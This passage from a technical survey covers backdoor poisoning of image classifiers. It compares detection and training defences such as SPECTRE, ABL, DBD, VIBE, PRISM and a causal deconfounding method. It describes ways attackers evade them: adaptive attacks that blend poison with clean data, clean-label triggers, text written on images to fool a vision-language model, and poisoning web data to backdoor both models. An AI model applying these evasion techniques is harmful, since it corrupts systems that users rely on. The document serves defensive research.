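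Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that, with real attacks, the direction that would reveal the poison is often one in which clean images vary little. Clean images vary a lot in some other directions for ordinary reasons. The method therefore measures how far out an image is in a direction relative to how much clean images vary in that direction.

The standard way to do this is whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If the defender whitens the ten points using their own variances, no direction stands out any more. Total distance from the average doesn't help either, because the marked horses inflated the variance used to rescale them. Their squared distance is 3.05, which is less than the 3.21 of two of the clean dogs.

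If we instead rescale using the variances of the eight clean dogs alone, which are 5 and 1, the clean dogs have a variance of 1 along both axes, while the horses are still 4 units out along the second. The second axis is now the top direction for all ten points. Measured from the clean average, each horse scores 16 and each dog scores 1.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that approximates the average and covariance of the clean majority even when a small share of the points are bad. The covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple method of this type for estimating averages. The method finds the direction of greatest variance, removes points that are unusually far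 along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance.

Robust estimation needs far more data than a class provides. The representations in Hayase and colleagues' experiments have 4,096 dimensions, and the number of images needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to at most around a hundred dimensions, choosing the number separately for each dataset. When the number was instead fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed no poisoned images in at least one experiment.

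After whitening, SPECTRE scores each image $\tilde h_i$ with a formula from the quantum entropy paper:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right)$$

$\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data, and $I$ is what it would be if all the images were clean. $Q$ gives more weight to directions with excess variance. If $\alpha$ is 0, all directions count equally, and if it is infinite, only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, equal weights missed three, and $\alpha = 4$ missed none.

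The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker adds images of trucks with one altered pixel and labels them "deer". In the last row, half of the poisoned images have one pixel altered and the other half have a different pixel altered, and the attacker alters both pixels at test time. The numbers are ASRs in percent, measured after retraining if a defence was used.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
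|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| 500, two pixels | 98.7 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned images, two of the defences made the attack stronger because they deleted clean deer images and left the poisoned ones, which then made up a larger share of the class. The clustering result is especially bad because the researchers had specified which cluster to delete from.

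Spectral signatures failed here against 250 poisoned images, although Tran and colleagues had used them to stop several attacks of that size. The classes and triggers were different, which apparently changed the result.

Much of the improvement comes from the robust estimate. Of 250 images with a striped trigger, SPECTRE removed 2 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening, and 248 with robust whitening.

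### Attacks that make the groups overlap

The defences described so far all depend on the poisoned images forming a distinct group. Correct labels alone can weaken this grouping, because training then does less to make the network treat the poisoned images differently. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images in the target class. The researchers specified which class to check, and the defence flagged 135 images, but in most of the class pairs tested, none of those were poisoned. In the best case, it caught about half of the poisoned images. SPECTRE did much better on the label-consistent attack, a different clean-label attack, and removed every poisoned image in all nine tests that Hayase and colleagues report.

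An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows which defence will be used. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around activation clustering without controlling the training. Qi and colleagues found a way that also works against the other two defences. They prepare the poisoned data so that the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the picture, instead of relying on the trigger as one overwhelming signal. The poisoned images then end up mixed in with the clean ones in the network's representations.

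They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 150 falsely labelled images, 0.3% of the training set. The table compares two ordinary attacks with adaptive versions. All the numbers are percentages except the silhouette score, which measures how well the poisoned and clean images separate.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by activation clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
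|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Overlay | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 | 0.26 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive overlay | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.11 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all of the poisoned images in the ordinary attacks and almost none in the adaptive attacks. When Qi and colleagues gave the ordinary attacks 300 poisoned images, SPECTRE still caught at least 98.7% of them, so the larger total number of images altered by the adaptive attacks (300 for the overlay and 450 for the patch) doesn't explain the difference.

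The adaptive overlay has a lower ASR than the ordinary one, and both adaptive attacks become much easier to detect when the number of falsely labelled images approaches 1,000. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could also still draw a line that partly separated them from the clean ones. The experiments therefore show that a backdoor doesn't always leave a cluster these defences can find, but they leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the two groups indistinguishable.

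The defences sometimes fail even against attackers who don't adapt to them. On a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from three ordinary attacks, including the overlay. Khaddaj and colleagues ran all three defences against a dirty-label attack on 1.5% of CIFAR-10. The backdoored model classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly, and the defences raised this to at most 31%. Abad and colleagues also found that spectral signatures often preserve clean accuracy without stopping the attack. Another approach is to prevent the cluster from forming, for example by learning the representations without the labels.

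### Rare images that look like poison

The score is calculated the same way whether or not there is an attacker. If the two points at $(0, 10)$ were correctly labelled photos of an unusual kind of dog, they would still score 64, and the defender would delete them.

The tests on merged classes don't settle this, because cats and dogs each made up half of "pets". A rare subgroup is a harder case. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Like Oil and Water*, using Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. Water birds on land are the smallest group. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data with triggered images falsely labelled as water birds, and clustered the representations within each class. The smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poison and 93.4% of the water birds on land. A defender who deleted it would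 lose nearly all the water birds on land, and a network trained on the remaining images would be even more likely to identify water birds by the water.

The poisoned images in this attack were particularly hard to tell apart from the rare group. They came from the most common groups, so they must have been mainly land birds on land, with the same kind of background as the rare water birds. But an attacker can choose such images.

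The clustering method in this experiment was meant to help rare groups by finding them and giving them more weight in training. On poisoned data, such methods also give more weight to the poisoned images, which in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also measured the damage from deletion, using a defence called EPIc. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 55% when the rare images stayed in the data and 41% when EPIc removed them. EPIc looks for unusual gradients (the weight changes that images call for in training) rather than unusual representations, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the defences above, though the problem probably does. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) proposes another deletion defence, based on how each image's loss changes during training, and warns that it may be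 more likely to flag images from small classes.

Chen and colleagues' reclassification test might still mark clean images of water birds on land as poisoned. A network trained without these images could easily label them as land birds, which the test treats as evidence of poison.

A person could do better by looking at the pictures, and Chen and colleagues suggest showing the defender a mosaic of each suspicious cluster. In their traffic-sign experiment, the mosaic was full of stop signs with sticky notes on them, all labelled as speed limits. The defender would see correct labels and no sticky notes in a mosaic of water birds on land, but also in a mosaic of poisoned images with correct labels and an invisible trigger.

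## Training a clean classifier on a poisoned dataset

A defender who controls the training can tolerate poisoned images in the dataset, as long as the finished network doesn't respond to the trigger. Ideally, the network would learn to recognise objects without ever learning the trigger. The defender has to achieve this without any trusted clean images.

Li and colleagues write the ideal as a loss. If $D_c$ is the set of clean images, $D_p$ the set of poisoned ones and $\ell$ the usual cross-entropy loss on one image, the defender wants to minimise

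$$\mathbb{E}_{D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{D_p}[\ell]$$

The minus sign means that training makes the network worse at predicting the labels attached to poisoned images. Computing this loss requires knowing which images are in $D_p$, so defenders need some clue to identify them. They mostly look at how fast the network learns an image or whether the label fits what the image shows, but both clues can be misleading.

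### Images that the network learns too fast

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), Li and colleagues' defence, relies on their finding that the loss falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Simply picking out the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because the loss on many clean images soon falls as low. In a test with a patch on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

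ABL therefore holds the clean images back. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the loss on each image with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label, the sign of the gradient flips and training raises the loss. The loss on clean images stays near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it overshoots this threshold. With this change, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned.

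The full procedure takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with the modified loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs, to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on the other images while raising it on the isolated ones. Raising a loss in this way is called gradient ascent.

If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images, an isolation rate of 1% leaves 4,500 of them in the dataset after step 2. When the researchers discarded the isolated 500 and trained a new network on the rest, the ASR was still 100%. Gradient ascent on the same 500 reduced it to 3.04%. This probably works because the poisoned images share one rule, so weakening "a square means dog" on 500 images also weakens it on the others. Isolating more images reduces the ASR further, but it also makes the network unlearn more clean images.

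Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. Isolating the images added less than 10% to the training time. The defence did worse against an overlay (16.23%) and against an attack that builds its trigger from ordinary image features (29.81%). Li and colleagues suspect that overlays are hard to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns. ABL's clean accuracy averaged 84.76%, compared with 89.12% for ordinary training on clean data, so they slightly overstate the result when they describe the two as the same.

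ABL makes the network unlearn the 1% of images it learned fastest, even when the dataset has no poison and those images are just easy. In Li and colleagues' test, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, found a much larger drop with a different network, from 95.0% to 85.2%. They also found ABL very sensitive to $\gamma$, so they tried four values against each attack and kept the one with the lowest ASR, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

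ABL can also miss poison that doesn't stand out. In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes only the labels, so the trigger has to be something that unaltered pictures can contain. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, tested ABL on two such attacks, and the ASR stayed at 99.6% and 100%.

### Learning representations without labels

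*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a decoupling-based defence (DBD). The defence starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns representations from the images without using the labels.

The particular method is SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of each picture by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the representations of two copies of the same picture, the loss is

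$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other copies in the batch. The loss is low when the two copies have similar representations that differ from those of other pictures.

In ordinary training, the false label "dog" trains the network to represent a marked horse differently from other horses. SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it avoids this effect. The marked horse still has a horse's shape and colours, and its representation ends up near those of other horses. SimCLR's random alterations to the images also help, since cropping can remove a square in the corner and blurring can damage a faint pattern.

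DBD then brings the labels back in stages:

1. Train everything except the final layer with SimCLR, for 100 epochs.
2. Freeze those layers and train the final layer on all the given labels, for 10 epochs. Keep the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest loss, which count as credible.
3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves. Repeat the sorting after every epoch.

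Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images. In the method Huang and colleagues use, the network predicts a label for each unlabelled image and then trains on that prediction. A marked image of a horse can therefore still help the network learn to recognise horses.

In ABL, a low loss suggests that an example is poisoned, but in DBD it suggests that the label is credible. ABL's network can learn the trigger, which makes the false labels easy to fit. DBD's final layer uses representations that place the marked horse among ordinary horses, so it can't easily classify that horse as a dog without misclassifying the others. To widen the gap between the losses of poisoned and clean examples, Huang and colleagues add a second term to the loss, the cross-entropy with the prediction and the label swapped.

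With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DBD reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.96% for a patch, from 98.25% to 1.73% for an overlay and from 98.64% to 0.39% for a warp. Clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. On 30 ImageNet classes, the ASR was at most 0.33%, and clean accuracy barely changed. Of the 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in each attack, DBD's sorting left only 8 for the patch, 6 for the overlay and 38 for the warp among the 25,000 images that kept their labels.

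Most of the protection comes from the label-free representations. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with ones learned with labels and kept the other stages, the attack success rate was at least 98.4% for every attack. When they kept the label-free representations but stopped after training the final layer in the ordinary way, the attack success rate was between 5% and 12%. Clean accuracy was only about 82% at that point, and fine-tuning raised it to about 92%.

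DBD is slow. Huang and colleagues say the three stages take roughly 4, 0.6 and 2 times as much computation as standard training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Sabolić and colleagues needed 8.5 hours for self-supervised training and another 5.4 hours for the rest of DBD.

### When the labels give no warning

DBD removes half the labels even if nobody has tampered with the data. It removes them from the images that look least like their class, so the network has no labels for the images that are hardest for it to classify. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests on clean data, DBD's accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

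*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a way to recover these hard images. The defence, called ASD, trains a copy of the network on the given labels for one epoch and measures how far each image's loss falls. The loss drops to about zero on poisoned images but falls less on hard clean ones. ASD needs a few images that the defender knows are clean, which is a small departure from the original aim. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on clean data was 93.3%, better than DBD's, but its average ASR over eight attacks was 42.7%.

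Clean-label attacks are a more basic problem for DBD. If the attacker adds stripes to a picture of a dog and leaves the label "dog", the picture's features lie among those of other dog pictures and its label fits. The loss is low, so DBD treats the label as credible, and fine-tuning can then teach the network that stripes mean "dog".

Huang and colleagues tested one clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack, and DBD reduced its ASR to 0.34%. They attribute this to the attack's adversarial changes, which make the dogs resemble other classes to a network, so the dogs end up scattered in the label-free representations. They extend this explanation to clean-label attacks in general, but SIG, the stripe attack described earlier, makes no adversarial changes. Its ASR against DBD was 100% in Sabolić and colleagues' tests and 97.5% in Xu and colleagues'.

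Even the label-consistent result varies between experiments. With DBD, Sabolić and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.0%, and Xu and colleagues measured 98.3%. Xu and colleagues poisoned half of the target class instead of a quarter, which might explain some of the difference.

An attacker could also design the trigger for self-supervised learning. Huang and colleagues tried this by looking for a trigger that would pull poisoned images into a separate cluster even without labels. Although they let the trigger cover the whole image, the ASR with DBD was only 1.02%. They think the trigger stopped working because DBD trains a new network, whose weights differ from those of the network used to design the trigger.

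A stronger example is CTRL, an attack that other researchers designed against self-supervised learning. When Sabolić and colleagues tested it against DBD, the ASR was 30.6% and clean accuracy was only 51.4%. But they found that saving the poisoned images in a standard 8-bit format was enough to cancel the attack's effect.

### Inferring the true labels

VIBE, Sabolić and colleagues' defence, corrects labels instead of removing them. It treats each given label $y$ as a possibly corrupted version of an unknown true label $l$:

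$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l} p(y \mid l, x)\; p(l \mid x)$$

The term $p(l \mid x)$ is the classifier the defender wants, and $p(y \mid l, x)$ describes how true labels turn into given ones, for example how often a horse gets the label "dog". The defender trains both together but keeps only the classifier. In principle, the attacker's rule ends up in the discarded term.

Since the true labels are unknown, VIBE uses variational inference, which replaces them with an estimated distribution $q$ and maximises a lower bound on how well the model explains the given labels:

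$$\ln p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid l, x)\, p(l \mid x)}{q(l \mid x, y)}\right]$$

Training alternates between two steps. One estimates $q$ for the training images, which gives each image a "pseudolabel". The other adjusts the network so that the classifier predicts the pseudolabels and the corruption model predicts the given labels.

Suppose an image of a horse has a square and the label "dog". The classifier currently gives "horse" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.02, and under the corruption model, 10% of horses and all dogs have the label "dog". The product for "horse" is $0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.098$, almost five times the product for "dog", which is $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$. VIBE also raises these products to a high power, 25 in the main experiments, so the pseudolabel becomes almost certainly "horse". It then rescales the results so that the total for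 each class matches an estimate of how common that class is, which prevents all the images from being assigned to a few classes.

The formula doesn't force $l$ to be the real class. A network that has fully learned the trigger, with $l$ equal to $y$ for every image, can fit the given labels just as well. The outcome depends on where training starts, so Sabolić and colleagues start from a network already trained with self-supervised learning on the same poisoned images. VIBE therefore uses much the same evidence as DBD, a mismatch between an image's label and its features in a network trained without labels, but it doesn't have to discard half the labels. The pseudolabels matched the true labels for 99% of images in CIFAR-10 and 95% in CIFAR-100.

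The table shows the ASRs, in percent, that Sabolić and colleagues report for all three defences on CIFAR-10. CLBA is a more recent clean-label attack. Qi and colleagues designed the adaptive attacks to mix poisoned images in with clean ones.

| Attack | Labels | No defence | ABL | DBD | VIBE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | false | 100.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overlay | false | 98.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
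| Warp (WaNet) | false | 98.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive patch | false | 80.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Adaptive overlay | false | 64.9 | 81.9 | 99.9 | 9.0 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 99.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Stripes (SIG) | correct | 98.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| CLBA | correct | 80.0 | 93.4 | 87.6 | 14.1 |

VIBE is the only one of the three that never fails badly, though it's often not the best against a particular attack. On clean data, its accuracy was 94.7%, 0.3 points below ordinary training. After self-supervised learning, it took 0.9 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.4 hours for DBD.

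In the VIBE paper's own tests, two clean-label attacks, SIG and CLBA, have the highest attack success rates (ASRs) against VIBE, although the paper calls clean-label attacks much easier to defend against. These attacks leave the given labels correct, so VIBE has no wrong labels to fix.

VIBE's results on clean-label attacks depend on an extra step before training. The defender links each image to its 50 nearest neighbours in the label-free representations, splits the images into one more group than there are classes, and deletes the most distant group if it lies beyond a set threshold. Without this step, the ASR was 14.0% for the label-consistent attack, 45.0% for SIG and 89.3% for CLBA. So VIBE handles clean-label attacks mainly by deleting outliers, much as spectral signatures does. An attack that keeps its images close to ordinary ones could avoid this deletion.

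The self-supervised stage is also open to attack. The CTRL attack had a success rate of 26.8% against VIBE. A more robust form of self-supervised learning reduced this to 4.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 71.6%.

The defender can avoid learning representations from the poisoned pictures by using a large network that someone else has trained. Sabolić and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, with its weights fixed. On the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes, every attack they tried had an ASR of at most 0.1% against VIBE. Even with an ordinary final layer trained on the poisoned labels, the average ASR was only 3.7%. But the outside model wasn't enough on its own on CIFAR-100, where the average ASR was 57.7% with the ordinary final layer and 0.0% with the better version of VIBE.

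### Checking images with a separate model

A model that was not trained on the poisoned dataset can also check whether a label fits a picture. CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can score how well a picture matches a class name.

Xu and colleagues' 2025 defence uses CLIP to sort the training data. It flags images whose assigned label gets a very low probability from CLIP, because that label is probably false. To catch clean-label poison, it also flags images that the suspect network has learned unusually well after five epochs, the same signal ABL uses. It then fine-tunes the backdoored network to unlearn the flagged images and match CLIP's predictions on them. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after the defence was 0.2%. The defence takes less than three minutes, not counting the time to train the backdoored network.

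PRISM, described by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, leaves the backdoored classifier as it is and checks its predictions when it is in use. It therefore needs no access to the training data or the classifier's weights. If the classifier predicts class $\hat y$ and the VLM gives each class $c$ a score $s_c$, PRISM computes

$$\Delta = \exp\left(s_{\hat y} - \max_{c \neq \hat y} s_c\right)$$

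For a horse with a square that the classifier calls a dog, the VLM's score for "dog" is well below its score for "horse", so $\Delta$ is close to zero. PRISM accepts a prediction only if $\Delta$ is above a threshold for that class:

$$\tau = \mu + \left(-2 + \tfrac{g}{2}\right)\sigma$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $g$ are the average, standard deviation and skewness of $\Delta$ for the class, and PRISM updates them as images come in. If PRISM rejects the classifier's prediction, it uses the VLM's answer. The VLM's scores combine how well the image matches the class name with how similar it is to images PRISM has already accepted for that class. This helps with classes the VLM recognizes poorly.

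The main gain is that correct labels in the training data no longer help the attacker. Whether the backdoor came from mislabelled horses or from correctly labelled dogs with stripes, the attacker eventually shows the classifier a horse and wants the answer "dog", which doesn't fit the picture. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. CLIP alone had a slightly lower ASR of 0.4%, but its accuracy was only 86.7%.

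PRISM can wrongly reject a correct prediction when the VLM is poor at recognising that type of image. CLIP alone recognised only 25.1% of a set of German traffic signs, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier. PRISM still kept the ASR at or below 6.7% in three attacks on these signs, but it lowered clean accuracy by up to 5.9 percentage points. Xu and colleagues warn that publicly available VLMs may not cover some specialised fields well enough for the check to be reliable.

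The defender now has to trust the VLM. One weakness is that the VLM can read text in images, so an attacker can write the name of the target class on the picture. This attack worked 60.1% of the time against CLIP alone and 15.6% of the time against PRISM. The researchers left out triggers that add real visual features of the target class, such as parts of a dog, because they don't count these as backdoors, but an attacker might use them anyway.

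The VLM could also have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found that this did almost no harm if its trigger or target class differed from the classifier's, but if both matched, the ASR was 100%. They argue that such an attack is much harder because the attacker would have to compromise two separately distributed models. That is reasonable, but VLMs learn from the kind of web data that Carlini and colleagues showed outsiders could cheaply tamper with. An attacker may be able to compromise both models without access to either company, by tampering with pictures that both companies download.

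## The backdoor attack as a confounder, and deconfounded representations

A classifier that connects a red square with "dog" has learned a real correlation, because the square predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned dataset. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this correlation using causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from mere correlations. The attacker both paints the square and writes the label, so the two go together although neither causes the other. The attack is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two things. Statisticians have a standard formula for removing a confounder's influence, but a defender can't apply it here, for reasons explained below. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to get a similar result.

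### The attack as a common cause

Zhang and colleagues draw a graph with three variables. $X$ is the image, $Y$ is its label in the dataset, and $B$ is the attack, which equals 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. Each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

- $X \to Y$: what the picture shows determines its label.
- $B \to X$: the attacker adds a trigger to the picture.
- $B \to Y$: the attacker changes the label.

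A network trained on this dataset can predict labels by learning what dogs look like, which corresponds to $X \to Y$. It can also use the path $X \leftarrow B \to Y$, because a square in the picture means that the attacker has altered it, and every picture the attacker altered is labeled "dog".

In causal inference, a back-door path is a non-causal route through a common cause. The term is unrelated to backdoor attacks, and many datasets that nobody has attacked contain back-door paths. In the pneumonia scans described earlier, the hospital is a confounder, and the route from the metal token through the hospital to the disease is a back-door path.

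The arrow from the image to the label can be read as the pixels causing a human annotator to choose a certain label. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) settle on this more concrete reading in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, after finding it not very natural to say either that pixels cause labels or that labels cause pixels. It works well here because an attacker who writes a false label is overruling the annotator.

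It also shows why the correlation breaks down after training. The arrow from the attack to the label exists only in the training data, so when the attacker puts a square on a new picture of a horse, the picture changes but the correct label is still "horse".

The graph fits dirty-label attacks better than clean-label ones. A clean-label attack changes no labels, so there is no arrow $B \to Y$. If anything, the arrow runs the other way, since the label determines which pictures the attacker alters. The trigger still predicts "dog", but the attack is no longer a common cause, so the argument for treating it as a confounder doesn't apply as it stands.

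### What adjustment would do

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 5% do. Hospital A's software puts a white border on 80% of its scans, and hospital B's puts one on 20%. At both hospitals, the border has nothing to do with the patient.

Of the 1,000 scans with a border, 800 come from hospital A and 200 from hospital B, so 240 + 10 = 250 of them show pneumonia, or 25%. Of the 1,000 scans without a border, 60 + 40 = 100 show pneumonia, or 10%, so a border seems to make pneumonia two and a half times as likely.

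The standard remedy is back-door adjustment, which *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) describes as calculating the effect separately for each value of the confounder and then averaging the results, weighted by how common each value is. In hospital A, the rate of pneumonia is 30% with or without a border, and in hospital B it is 5% either way. Each hospital supplies half the scans, so the adjusted rate is $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 17.5\%$ for both kinds of scan, and the border's apparent effect disappears.

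For images and attacks, the formula is

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B)\, P(B)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means that someone sets the image by hand instead of observing whichever image the data contain. This cuts the arrow from $B$ to $X$, because the attack no longer influences which image appears. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (2021), which uses the same formula for graph data, points out that the cut changes neither how common each value of the confounder is, $P(B)$, nor how the label responds to a given combination of image and confounder, $P(Y \mid X, B)$. Both are properties of the original data, so in principle they can be measured without intervening.

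Ordinary training estimates something slightly different:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B)\, P(B \mid X)$$

The only change is the weight at the end. $P(B)$ is the share of all images that are poisoned, while $P(B \mid X)$ is the probability that this image is poisoned, given what it looks like. For a horse with a red square, $P(B=1 \mid X)$ is 1 because every training image with a square came from the attacker, so the label is certain to be "dog".

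With 1% of the dataset poisoned, adjustment would give

$$P(\text{dog} \mid do(X)) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times P(\text{dog} \mid X, B = 0)$$

If clean horses with squares are always labelled "horse", the result is 0.01, and the classifier would answer "horse" with 99% confidence.

### Why the defender can't use the formula

Zhang and colleagues say they don't use the formula because the defender doesn't know $B$. Using it would require sorting the images into poisoned and clean ones, and a defender who could do that would just delete the poisoned ones.

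Even a perfect list of poisoned images would leave a second problem. The formula requires $P(\text{dog} \mid X, B=0)$, the probability that a horse with a red square is labelled "dog" when nobody has tampered with it. Clean images don't have the square, so the dataset contains no examples from which to estimate this term. In the hospital example, the comparison was possible because both hospitals had scans with and without borders.

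Positivity requires every value of the variable under study to have some chance of occurring at every value of the confounder. It fails for triggered images, which are the ones that matter.

A network can still produce an answer for an image unlike any in its training data. It might treat a marked horse like an unmarked one and so classify it correctly. But this assumes that the square makes no difference, which is what the adjustment was supposed to achieve. The causal graph shows what is wrong with the data, but another assumption is needed to justify the network's answers for images unlike those it was trained on.

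A defender would rather have only the term for $B=0$ than the adjusted average. If half the dataset were poisoned, the average would still give "dog" a probability of at least 0.5 for a marked horse.

### Training one network to absorb the trigger

Zhang and colleagues' method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), relies on the finding, described earlier, that networks usually learn triggers faster than objects. They therefore assume that a network trained for only a few epochs recognizes the trigger well and the objects poorly.

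CBD trains two networks on the poisoned data. The biased network, $f_B$, trains in the ordinary way for about five epochs, and then the defender freezes its weights. The clean network, $f_C$, trains for 100 epochs with a loss that discourages it from learning what the biased network has learned. The defender keeps only the clean network.

Each network produces a representation of every image, which in this method is a list of 64 numbers. Call the biased network's representation $R$ and the clean network's $Z$. A deconfounded representation is one that leaves out the confounder's influence, so ideally $Z$ would describe the horse and say nothing about the square. CBD's objective is to minimise

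$$\beta\, I(Z;X) \;-\; I(Z;Y) \;+\; I(Z;R)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(Z;R) = \sum_{z,r} p(z,r) \log \frac{p(z,r)}{p(z)\,p(r)}$$

The mutual information between $Z$ and $R$ is zero only when the two are independent. If both were the result of the same fair coin toss, it would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The clean network's representation should hold little information about the image in general, a lot about the label, and none about the biased network's representation. None of these quantities can be calculated directly for a real network, so CBD replaces each with one that is easier to calculate.

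**Little about the image.** The term $I(Z;X)$ discourages the network from storing details that it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit for it by treating each representation as a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and variances $\sigma_d^2$, and comparing it with a standard bell curve:

$$I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu(x)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d \left(\sigma_d^2 - \log \sigma_d^2 - 1\right)\right]$$

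If the variances are fixed, only $\|\mu(x)\|^2$ can change, so the network can lower the bound by keeping its representations small. CBD therefore penalises this term, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ of 0.001 or less. However, Zhang and colleagues fix the variances at zero, which makes $-\log \sigma_d^2$ infinite and the bound meaningless. The penalty may still be useful, but it is closer to an ordinary penalty on large representations than to a real bound on information.

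**A lot about the label.** Maximising $I(Z;Y)$ amounts to making the label predictable from the representation, and the usual cross-entropy loss already does this. CBD changes it by giving each image a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_C(x)}$$

$\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_C$ are the biased and clean networks' losses on that image. For a horse marked with a square and labeled "dog", the biased network has a loss of 0.01 because it has learned the trigger, while the clean network is still guessing among ten classes and has a loss of 2.3. The weight is therefore $0.01/2.31$, or about 0.004. For an ordinary but difficult picture of a dog, the biased network might have a loss of 1.8 and the clean network 0.6, which gives a weight of $1.8/2.4 = 0.75$. After weighting, the marked horse contributes about 0.01 to the loss and the difficult dog 0.45, so the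 clean network can reduce its loss much more by learning to recognize dogs.

The weighted loss on an image never exceeds the biased network's loss on it, because $\mathrm{CE}_C/(\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_C)$ is always below 1. If the biased network has fully learned the trigger, the poisoned images contribute very little to the weighted loss, however many there are.

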